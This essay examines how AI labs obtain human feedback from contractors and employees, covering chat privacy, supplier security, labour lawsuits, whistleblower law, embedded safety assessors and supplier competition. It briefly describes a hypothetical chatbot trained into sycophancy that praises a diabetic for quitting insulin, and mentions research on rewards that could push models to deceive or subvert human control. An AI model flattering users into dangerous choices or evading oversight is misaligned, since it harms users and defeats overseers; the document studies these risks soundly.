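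The dashboard leaves out the user's name but sometimes includes a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, which can include where in the world they may live. OpenAI first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, its model for removing personal details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

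In a post about its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI described plans under which only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Project Lily doesn't contradict this, because the passage is about future safety checks, not training. But a user who read it could easily have concluded that strangers would almost never see an ordinary chat.

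Reviewers would see the same conversations whether or not the developer employed them directly. Suppose 300 reviewers each read 40 conversations a day, one conversation in ten contains something that identifies the user, and the filter misses 2% of those. The reviewers would then see 24 identifiable conversations a day. Halving the filter's miss rate would reduce that to 12.

Employment could reduce the chance that a reviewer misuses the conversations she reads. The lab could have her work in an office without her phone, and she would have a steady job to lose. Employing her directly would also keep the conversations out of a supplier's systems, if the supplier had been storing them. But an employee may be able to find out whose conversation she is reading if the lab's internal systems let her look up the account. Private data isn't always safe inside a company either, as Meta's paused programme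 for training AI on its staff's work showed.

Users would probably be somewhat safer if a small team of employees read their conversations, mostly because fewer people would have access and the lab would control it. The lab could get much of the same benefit by removing the memory summary when a task doesn't need it and by showing contractors fewer real conversations. None of these changes addresses consent, since a user who told ChatGPT to keep a secret would probably object to an employee reading it too.

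### How easily a lab can change supplier

A lab that can replace a supplier within weeks has less need to employ raters just to keep its work going. The reaction to Meta's investment in Scale suggests that replacement is easy. *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a "huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale. ARPU, summarising Reuters, reports that top labs' demand for Handshake, another supplier, tripled overnight, and that the head of a third, Labelbox, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* says that a Handshake update from April 2026 describes data labeling as a commodity service with low switching costs.

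These companies were competing for Scale's customers, so they had reason to make the change sound quick and easy. Google began talks with other suppliers within a week, but nobody has published how long the replacements took to match Scale's work. OpenAI said its withdrawal took months. It had been giving more work to Mercor and other existing suppliers before the withdrawal was complete, which is easier than starting with new ones.

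Even a three-week interruption would delay about $12 million of work for a lab that spends $200 million a year with a supplier, as Google planned to. The lab could probably get everyday comparisons elsewhere. It would have more trouble replacing the supplier's auditors, who have learned how the lab settles borderline cases, or finding another virologist in the middle of a weapons test.

Low switching costs protect a lab from a supplier that raises its price, but each switch exposes the lab's secrets to another company. The lab has to explain its standards to the new supplier, and people at the old one still remember them.

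ARPU also reported that, after the deal, many labs were looking to build internal teams of expert labelers. Any teams they built have not replaced outside suppliers on a large scale, given how much model developers were paying Mercor a year later.

### Security without employing the raters

A lab that keeps using suppliers can limit what they learn in several ways. The ratings in this table are judgments about how well each measure would have worked in the cases above, since nobody has measured the actual effects.

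| Measure | If a rival buys the supplier | If thieves break in | If workers serve several labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting projects between suppliers | Limits what the rival can learn | Limits the loss from each break-in | Little help if the same people work for both |
| Hiding the lab's name from workers | No help, because the supplier knows it | Some help, if the files omit it too | Some help, unless workers recognise the model |
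| Giving access only through the lab's software | Protects files, but not what managers remember | A lot of help | Lets the lab record and end each person's access |
| Inspecting the supplier | Some help | Some help | Little help |

Splitting projects among several suppliers raises the chance that at least one of them is broken into. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, and break-ins are independent. A lab with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything it shared. If it divides the work equally among four, it is almost certain not to lose everything, but it has a 19% chance of losing at least a quarter. If all four need a copy of the same guidelines, the chance that the guidelines are stolen also rises from 5% to 19%. The lab should therefore divide work by subject and give each supplier only the instructions for its part. In practice, break-ins aren't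 fully independent. The LiteLLM attack, for example, reached thousands of companies at once.

Splitting work among suppliers is more clearly useful for keeping it going. If one of two equal suppliers stops, the other has to double its output to make up the loss, but with three, the remaining two each have to increase their output by half.

Hiding the lab's name is easy, but raters then find it harder to question the people who wrote the instructions. It also does not work when raters can recognise the product, as the contractors on Project Lily could.

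The lab gains more by making raters work inside its own software. It can then show one task at a time, block downloads, record who opened what and remove a person's access immediately. A supplier would hold its workers' names and pay records but few of the lab's files. For this to work, the lab also has to run the discussion channels, where guidelines and corrections often circulate, and forbid the supplier to take screenshots. These measures can't stop someone from photographing a screen or remembering what was on it.

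Inspections can test some of a supplier's promises. Scale cites SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common security standards, in its assurances. A certificate for either is a useful start, but the supplier usually chooses and pays the certifier. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a class action that connects the Mercor breach to Delve, a firm at the centre of what the site calls a "fake compliance scandal". Even if that allegation fails, it gives labs a reason to negotiate the right to send their own inspectors, who could check where the supplier keeps old projects and whether it deletes them. If a competitor buys a stake in the supplier, the contract can also let the lab leave at once and require the supplier to delete the lab's files.

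Inspectors could also look for the weakness that the LiteLLM attackers exploited. Computers set to stay on an earlier version were unaffected, while those that automatically fetched the newest one were at risk. An inspector could find the automatic update setting months before an attack, but an annual inspection would be too slow to catch a compromised version that was available for only 40 minutes.

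## Establishing who answers for the workers and their judgments

A lab that makes raters work inside its own software to protect its secrets starts to look like their employer, because courts usually decide who employs someone partly by who controls the work. The lab can therefore owe duties to raters who have never been on its payroll.

Those duties concern pay, notice and safe conditions. Responsibility for what the workers teach the model is separate and may lie with a different company. For example, a supplier might owe a rater overtime pay, while the lab might be responsible for the harmful instruction it wrote and she followed.

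### Who counts as the employer

The law treats an independent contractor as someone running her own business, so she has few of an employee's rights. Employees' rights in California include a minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, according to Clarkson, a law firm that has sued two suppliers on behalf of raters. Contractors have none of these rights. Even so, American employers can generally dismiss an individual employee without notice, although federal law requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs.

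A worker can also have two employers for the same job. If a supplier pays a rater but the lab sets her hours or can discipline her, the lab may be a joint employer and share the supplier's legal duties. Different laws use different tests for employment, so the same rater may be an employee under one law and a contractor under another.

| Legal question | Test | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Does California wage law protect her? | ABC test | Whether the company can prove three things that make her independent |
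| Does the federal minimum wage apply to her? | Economic reality test | Whether she depends on the company for work or is really in business for herself |
| Does a second company also have to bargain with her union? | Joint employer test | Whether it has substantial, direct control over matters such as pay, hours, dismissal or supervision |

The ABC test is the strictest of these for companies. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that a company must prove that a worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. If the company fails to prove even one of these, the worker is an employee.

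Suppose a copywriter in Los Angeles writes rubrics through a marketplace that times her with monitoring software. The marketplace may struggle to show that she is free from its control. It could argue that its usual business is matching people to projects, and Bianet describes such platforms as labour middlemen. But if it sells the finished data, writing rubrics also looks like part of its usual business. A lawyer with her own clients is more obviously independent, but the company must still prove all three points unless one of the law's exemptions for certain professions applies.

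A lab that contracts directly with specialists in California to avoid a supplier's margin would face the same test. Producing feedback is arguably part of its usual business of building models. If a court agreed, the lab would owe penalties and the employment costs that direct contracting was supposed to avoid.

### What the American lawsuits have settled

Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, sued the company in December 2024, alleging that it took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement, which a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved, covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the workers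 were employees. In an article that also advertises for clients, King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, treats the payment as a sign of how hard the ABC test is to meet, but settling may also just have been cheaper than a trial.

Other claims against Scale show how workers' employment status can obscure what their jobs involve. Chloe Agape started at Scale as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee by the following March and moved to a salary in June. According to her lawsuit, which Gazetteer SF reported, she did similar work in all three positions. She sued on 9 May 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company. In a separate case, workers on Scale's Outlier platform said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

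Surge AI and Mercor face similar suits over how they classify workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports a proposed class action in California on behalf of annotators who worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. The Mercor case, filed in Texas in May 2026, could be much larger. Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026) describes a claim that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits.

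Payroll taxes alone would be substantial. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star, and American employers pay 7.65% of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare. That would come to about $306,000 a day, or $112 million a year, though the true figure would be lower because some of the contractors live abroad.

Mercor has asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker would replace the court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration clauses often require workers to bring their claims individually. If 30,000 people each had a claim worth $2,000, a class action would put $60 million at stake. If only 2% of them arbitrated individually, the total would be $1.2 million. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations together.

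For some workers, employment status determines whether anyone has to pay for all their hours. 凤凰网 describes Chris, a television writer who feared that Mercor would remove him from a project if he seemed slow. He read the instructions with the monitoring software off, and when he went over the time limit, he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. On another project, the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Someone paid $45 an hour who still needed eight hours would effectively earn less than $20 an hour. American employers generally have to pay employees for work they know or should know about, even if they didn't ask for it, while contractors have to rely on their contracts.

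### When the raters are a supplier's employees

The people who rate Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, are already employees, so their disputes are of a different kind. Fortune (2025) reported that the Alphabet Workers Union had filed a complaint on behalf of a group of about 1,800. The union alleged that GlobalLogic illegally restricted staff from discussing their pay and fired one for starting such conversations.

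The Nation (2025) reviewed a recording in which a GlobalLogic manager encouraged raters to chat about films and pets but called talk of money and days off inappropriate for work. The next day one of the raters, Ricardo Levario, sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. GlobalLogic said he had broken its policy on social spaces, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Levario and another rater took their cases to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces American union law. Their claims are still allegations, but they could bring them because they were employees. The law that protects conversations about pay does not cover independent contractors.

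The clearest ruling on whether Google shares a supplier's duties as an employer concerns writers rather than raters. In *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), the NLRB ordered Google to bargain with a union of writers and designers who produced content for it but worked for the outsourcing firm Accenture Flex. Google told the board that it had stopped setting pay and benefit standards for Accenture Flex in July 2024, and that this removed an important reason for treating it as an employer. The board refused to consider this because the change came after the original hearing and Google had not asked to reopen the case.

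Google's argument could discourage labs from protecting raters. Requiring suppliers to pay raters at least $20 an hour protects them, but it is also evidence that the lab controls their pay, so the lab's lawyers may advise it to drop the requirement. The Alphabet Workers Union accuses Google of reorganising its operations in many ways to escape the ruling. According to Allen Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (2026), Google says it has no objection to the union but isn't the employer and shouldn't be involved.

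Both sides are now challenging the order in a federal appeals court, as Katherine Smith reports in *Union, Google Draws 9th Circuit In Joint-Employer Dispute* (2026). The writers had won recognition for their union in November 2023, 28 months before the board ordered Google to negotiate. The board also refused to make Google compensate the writers for the delay. Most feedback projects would be over long before such a case finished.

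### Kenya and the European Union

Kenyan courts have considered whether a technology company is responsible for an overseas supplier's workers. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued both Sama and Meta in 2022 over his working conditions and his dismissal after he tried to organise colleagues. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023 when Sama stopped moderating for Meta and made them redundant. A judge found provisionally that Meta was their primary employer and Sama its agent. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed both cases to proceed, without deciding whether Meta owed the workers anything.

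A lab that buys ratings from Nairobi therefore can't count on distance to protect it. But the moderators had an unusually strong argument because they applied Meta's rules in Meta's systems every day. A Kenyan contractor who does a two-day project for an unnamed client would find it much harder to show who controlled her work.

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this problem of proof. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, national law must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A platform may not let software decide to close a worker's account, and it must explain any decision to close one. It also may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. These rules cover people working in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

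An expert marketplace that monitors its contractors with software probably counts as a platform, so the directive could make it the employer of a French lawyer who writes rubrics through it. But the presumption of employment applies to the platform, not its customers. A lab would mostly face higher prices or a marketplace that recruits fewer people in Europe.

### Following one bad instruction

The public will usually hold the lab responsible for the model, no matter who pays the raters. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective model could claim against its developer without proving negligence. The lab would then need to find out where the fault came from.

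Suppose a lab wants its chatbot to be kinder, so a researcher writes, "Prefer the reply that makes the user feel supported." The supplier's project lead notices that raters disagree about replies that challenge the user. She knows the client checks agreement rates, so she adds a rule to mark down any reply that contradicts the user. A rater then compares two replies to a man who says he will stop taking his heart medication because he feels fine. One praises him for trusting his body, and the other urges him to ring his doctor first. The rater thinks the second is better but follows the rule and picks the first, as do hundreds of other raters. Months later, the chatbot trained on their ratings congratulates a diabetic for giving up insulin.

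Nobody in this example meant any harm, and the lab may never have seen the rule that caused the problem. The table lists the records a lab would need to keep to find the cause, and how each could go missing.

| Decision | Who makes it | Record needed | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model should do | Researcher at the lab | Dated guideline with its author's name | Someone changes it in a chat message |
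| How raters should apply it | Supplier's project lead | Every version that raters saw | The supplier keeps it in its own files |
| Which reply is better | Rater | Her choice, the version she used and any objection | The software saves only her choice |
| What the raters concluded together | Lab's data team | Each person's vote | The team keeps only the majority's answer |
| What to train on | Lab's engineers | Which data went into which model | Someone merges the files under a new name |

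The supplier's version of the instructions is probably the easiest to lose, even when the supplier drafted part of the standard, as Surge AI reportedly did for Claude.

A good record also makes the fault cheaper to repair. If a lab collected 200,000 comparisons over 20 weeks, 4% of them about health, and the bad rule was in force for two weeks, it would need to have 800 comparisons judged again. With a version number on each comparison, the lab could find those 800 and redo them for $20,000, at $25 each. Without version numbers, it would have to recheck all 8,000 health comparisons, for $200,000. It would have to retrain the model in either case.

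The rater was best placed to notice the problem, since only she read the rule next to the man's message. She could have objected in the project's Slack channel, but the person reading it might well have been the project lead who wrote the rule. 凤凰网 interviewed more than 30 workers across this supply chain and found that they knew very little about it. Projects have code names, and if workers discover who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, even colleagues. Chris sometimes saw people mention in Slack that a difficult task had gone over its time limit, and those people were gone by the next day. Objecting also takes time, and a rater who is already late may not be paid for it.

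A lab could fix much of this without hiring the workers itself. It could add a button for objecting to an instruction, pay workers for the time this takes, and send the objections straight to its own staff. Sending them to the supplier will achieve little, since the supplier may have written the bad instruction. Workers' contracts should also say that objecting can't count against their speed.

### Whether the law protects a rater who speaks up

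California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report dangers if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also protected contractors, but the final law doesn't mention them. A red-teamer who tests whether a model will help build a biological weapon is therefore probably protected if she is on the lab's payroll, but probably not if she works for a supplier, unless a court decides that the lab is her employer too.

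Employment alone would not be enough for the law to protect the rater in the example. Comparing replies about medication is probably not a responsibility the law covers. It protects reports about breaches of its own rules and about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. An assistant that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time is unlikely to count as such a risk.

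Broader whistleblower laws reach further:

| Law | Does it reach a supplier's workers? | What can they report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, including individual contractors, against the company that engages them | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
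| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, it names people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

New York's law fits the medication example best, but it might not stop the lab from quietly asking the supplier to drop the rater, because it is aimed at whoever engaged her. The EU directive deals with this more directly, since it counts blacklisting and ending a contract early as retaliation. But a rater would be protected only if she reported a breach of EU law, and a badly worded instruction may not be one.

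Confidentiality agreements have limits too. American trade-secrets law lets anyone, including a contractor, disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A rater who is afraid to name her client even to a colleague may not know this. Labs could require suppliers to explain this to raters in plain language and to give them the name and address of someone at the lab who handles complaints.

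### What labs have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and to keep technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their data. The EU's AI Office can ask to see that documentation and could use it to trace a dataset to its supplier. Neither requirement makes developers publish what raters earn, where they live or what instructions they followed.

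The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by academic researchers, is more specific. Its 2023 edition scored ten developers on whether they disclosed seven facts about data labour, including who employed the workers, where they were, what they earned and what instructions they received. The developers got 17% of the available points. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed many of the questions.

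The index measures disclosure, not conduct, so a company could score well while disclosing very low pay. Some labs promise good conduct but don't publish the figures needed to check it. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic said it would work only with platforms that pay fairly and meet its wellness standards for crowd workers. Publishing the minimum hourly rate and the name of each platform would let workers report breaches. It would also give a union's lawyers the kind of evidence that worked against Google.

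### Employees depend on the lab too

Employing raters directly reduces many of these problems. One company owes the wages, writes the instructions and keeps the records, so nobody can blame a supplier. The rater knows whose model she is training and can ask the researcher what "supported" means. An in-house manager could still add the same bad rule to raise agreement rates, but the lab would have her version of the instructions on its own computers.

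But an employee who objects is challenging the company that pays her salary. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

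The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

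Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers disclosed. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, since they may not know what they are allowed to say. The three researchers raised this fear in their letter. They were well known in their field and could get worldwide press coverage, whereas a trainer on $45 an hour would have fewer resources and get less attention.

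Outside raters can be more independent, but only if they don't need the work. A cardiologist who earns 3% of her income from rating can refuse an instruction and lose very little. Rating was Chris's only source of income. A contractor on Mercor's marketplace may depend on two companies, because Mercor can remove her and gets most of its revenue from companies that build AI models. Employed trainers at least know who can dismiss them, though xAI's layoffs show how little warning they may get.

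### Bringing independent assessors inside

A lab can employ its raters and still let outsiders examine the results. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors will study how models behave and the systems that monitor them, but part of the work bears on feedback, because a badly designed reward could give models an incentive to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training creates such an incentive.

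Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The table compares the position of Transluce's assessors with that of people who do feedback work.

| | Employed trainer | Marketplace contractor | Transluce's assessor |
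|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays her | The lab | The marketplace | Transluce |
| Who can stop her work | The lab | The marketplace, or the lab by ending the project | Transluce, or OpenAI by refusing access |
| Whom she can question | Colleagues | Usually the supplier's managers | OpenAI's researchers, within agreed limits |
| What she may publish | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | A report, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
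| Where she can appeal | Her managers | The supplier | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of its foundation's board |

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee will receive the complete report. Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for and didn't get. This disclosure is useful because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the training data can discount a reassuring conclusion.

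The access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

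The rules on conversations matter particularly for feedback work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A trainer could tell an assessor that a rule rewards flattery, but without the developer's confirmation, the assessor would have to find the rule in a document before publishing the claim. This is another reason for keeping every version of the guidelines.

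Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but doubts that all four organisations are equally independent. Goodfire's work looks to him like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

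A lab could give assessors a cheaper, more specific task by letting them draw a random sample of human judgments, each with the instructions the rater saw. If a bad rule affected 1% of judgments, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected judgment. If it affected 0.1%, the assessors would need about 3,000 for the same chance. They would still have to recognise the fault, so they should be free to interview the raters privately, including any who work for a supplier.

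## Weighing the effect on competition between AI developers

Employing raters, keeping every version of their instructions and letting in outside assessors all cost money, and a lab with hundreds of millions of users can afford them more easily than a start-up. The choice between employees and suppliers therefore affects who can compete. If the largest labs stopped buying feedback, the suppliers that serve other developers might shrink and charge more. If a large lab bought one of those suppliers, it might stop the supplier from serving rival labs.

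### Why shared suppliers help smaller labs

*The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) explains when specialist suppliers appear. Stigler treated a company as a collection of functions, some of which get cheaper per unit the more a company does of them. A young industry is often too small to keep a specialist in one of these functions in business, so each company does the work itself. Specialists take over as the industry grows, and companies take the work back if the industry declines. Early cotton mills, for example, built machines in their own workshops, and a separate machinery industry grew out of this. Stigler thought that a mature industry could even leave the training of skilled workers to specialists.

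He had little statistical evidence. The share of American multi-plant manufacturing companies with plants at successive stages of production fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937, but he acknowledged that these companies might still have produced a growing share of total output.

Feedback work has developed roughly as he would have expected. OpenAI screened and trained its about 40 InstructGPT labelers itself, but labs can now buy the same service from a marketplace with tens of thousands of contractors.

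Suppose it costs $50 million a year to recruit and vet a network of specialists, however much anyone uses it. This adds $50 to the cost of each hour for a lab that buys a million hours a year, and $500 for a lab that buys 100,000. A market of one large lab and ten small ones of these sizes would buy two million hours a year.

| Arrangement | Network cost per hour, large lab | Network cost per hour, small lab |
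|---|---|---|
| Every lab builds its own network | $50 | $500 |
| All eleven share one supplier | $25 | $25 |
| Two equal suppliers each build a network | $50 | $50 |
| The large lab leaves the shared supplier and builds its own | $50 | $50 |
| The large lab stays but bargains its share down to $10 | $10 | $40 |

Leaving the shared supplier would cost the large lab $25 million a year. It might still leave if it valued better feedback or secrecy at more than that. But its departure would also cost the ten small labs a total of $25 million, and it has no reason to consider their loss.

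A single supplier is the cheapest arrangement only if it passes its savings on to customers. Stigler pointed out that even a specialist with no competitors can't charge customers more than it would cost them to do the work themselves. In this example, that limit is $50 for the large lab and $500 for a small one. Small labs therefore have much more to gain from a second supplier, even though the industry would then pay for two networks.

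The $500 figure is an upper limit. A start-up that needs only tax advice can find 20 accountants without building a network of 30,000 people. It can also pay someone else to recruit its employees. According to Sacra's *Mercor*, Mercor places people directly with companies for a fee that is typically 30%.

De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, extend Stigler's argument and find that coordination failures can keep specialist suppliers from appearing even when they would be useful. For example, nobody may want to build an expensive network before it has customers, and potential customers may do the work themselves because nobody has built one. Large labs' orders probably helped feedback suppliers overcome this problem. If those labs did all the work on some new kind of training task in house from the start, small labs might never get a supplier for it.

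### How a lab could use a supplier against its rivals

Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its power over one market to restrict output in another. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) focuses particularly on bottlenecks, meaning inputs that competitors need and can't get elsewhere. A lab might try to create a bottleneck by buying a human feedback supplier and refusing to serve rival labs.

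Sceptics reply that such a purchase changes very little. If a lab with 10% of its market buys a supplier with 10% of its own, other companies still have 90% of both markets. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) presents a model in which the purchase can still hurt rivals. Suppose two suppliers can each provide an hour of feedback for $100, and competition keeps the price there. If one lab buys the first supplier and stops it selling to a rival lab, the second supplier no longer has a competitor for the rival's business and might raise its price to $130.

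But the first supplier could then profit by offering the rival lab $129. The second would reply with $128, and the price would fall back to $100. Choi and Yi (1996), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment*, explain that the plan fails unless the lab can commit its supplier to staying out.

They also describe how this might happen without a promise. If switching suppliers costs customers a little, a lab that owns a supplier may invest less in lowering that supplier's costs, because its rivals would share the benefit. The supplier's costs then stay high, so it is less of a threat to the other supplier, which can charge more. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) adds that customers may avoid a supplier owned by a competitor because they expect worse service. Customers of feedback suppliers also worry about their secrets. After Meta bought its stake in Scale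 AI, Google reportedly made plans to leave, although Scale wanted to keep it as a customer. Rival labs' own distrust can therefore cost them a supplier just as a refusal to sell would, and having other suppliers protects them.

Foreclosure is more of a danger when suppliers can't meet everyone's needs. Hart and Tirole (1990) show in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that a company may then buy a supplier to get its output first, and that a rival left short may give up or buy a supplier of its own. They suggest that competition authorities focus on purchases that would significantly harm rivals, especially those involving large or efficient companies. On that advice, a lab's purchase of Mercor would deserve a close look because so many other labs use it, while the purchase of a small firm that already worked almost entirely for the buyer would not.

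A lab can also benefit from making feedback more expensive for its rivals without cutting them off. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyse a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Higher costs make the small firms sell less, which pushes the price up. It follows from their model that, before the dominant firm adjusts its own sales, the price rises by

rivals' cost increase / (1 + d / (s × (1 − σ)))

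Here, when the price rises 1%, customers buy d% less and the small firms produce s% more, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If d is 1, s is 2 and the dominant firm has half the market, the price rises by half as much as the small firms' costs. Adding $10 to their costs is then profitable for the dominant firm as long as it adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

Leaving a shared supplier is a poor way to raise rivals' costs. In the fixed-cost example, it would add $25 an hour to the large lab's costs as well as to its rivals'. Feedback also fits the formula only loosely, because a lab pays for feedback when it trains a model, not each time someone uses the model. More expensive feedback would hurt a rival mainly by leading it to train a worse model or to stop competing.

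Buying up scarce experts might be a better way to hold back rivals. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) studies "overbuying", in which a company buys more of an input than it needs in order to raise the price for others. Suppose only 40 virologists have the right experience to test a model's safeguards. A lab could pay each of them $200,000 a year to work for nobody else, or $8 million in total. The same offer to 100,000 lawyers would cost $20 billion. Exclusive contracts are therefore a more plausible threat to competition in very narrow fields than in law or accounting.

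New rules can unintentionally have a similar effect. Salop and Scheffman (1983) cite an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large ones with more machinery. A law that required every AI developer to employ its raters might protect the workers, but it would also give small labs fixed costs they now avoid by sharing suppliers.

Evidence that companies foreclose rivals is mixed. Riordan's review includes studies finding that American cable companies that owned channels were less likely to carry competitors' channels, but also sold more subscriptions. Oil refiners that owned petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where they competed more with independent stations. But in cement and concrete, prices tended to fall as companies at different stages of production combined.

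### The suppliers in 2026

These theories hold only if suppliers are scarce or hard to replace, and the recent history of feedback work suggests that most are neither. The table uses reported and estimated revenue. Mercor's 2025 figure is calculated from The Information's report on the company's growth in the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
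| Scale AI | $870 million | Just under $1 billion | Meta holds 49% |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | $1.4 billion | Its founder holds about 75% |
| Mercor | At most a few tens of millions | About $360 million | Its founders, staff and many investors |

Surge AI's rise is strong evidence that a new supplier can succeed. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 without outside investors, and five years later its annual revenue was more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying a Reuters report, and Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026). According to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), Chen started with his own savings and charged two to five times Scale's rates, and Surge had only 110 employees when it overtook its larger competitor. If that is right, labs don't choose suppliers on price alone. They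 can apparently judge a supplier after buying thousands of rubrics, even though they may be unable to judge a single one.

Mercor grew even faster. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment service for software engineers, and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking for specialists, according to 凤凰网. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026. That already exceeded the $2.8 billion Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year, according to 茄子.

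Both of these companies grew while demand was rising very quickly, which gave newcomers room. Entering the market may be harder today, because a newcomer would have to compete with Mercor, which has a large network of experts and raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. But there are other established suppliers, including Turing, Labelbox, Invisible, Prolific and Handshake, which draws on its academic network. These companies compete hard for the same labs. Scale once sued Mercor, accusing it of misusing confidential documents about Scale's customers, but later dropped the case.

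Model developers provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two newer labs, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which makes open-source models. The newer labs can therefore hire from much the same pool of specialists as the established ones without having built it. Mercor also plans to sell to Chinese developers from an office in Asia, which would widen access further. This would probably increase competition between labs, though some American labs may be unhappy that their orders helped pay for the network of specialists.

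Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI developers, invested in Mercor's November round, according to Foody. Its investment is less worrying for competition than a lab's would be, because Nvidia generally benefits when more companies train models.

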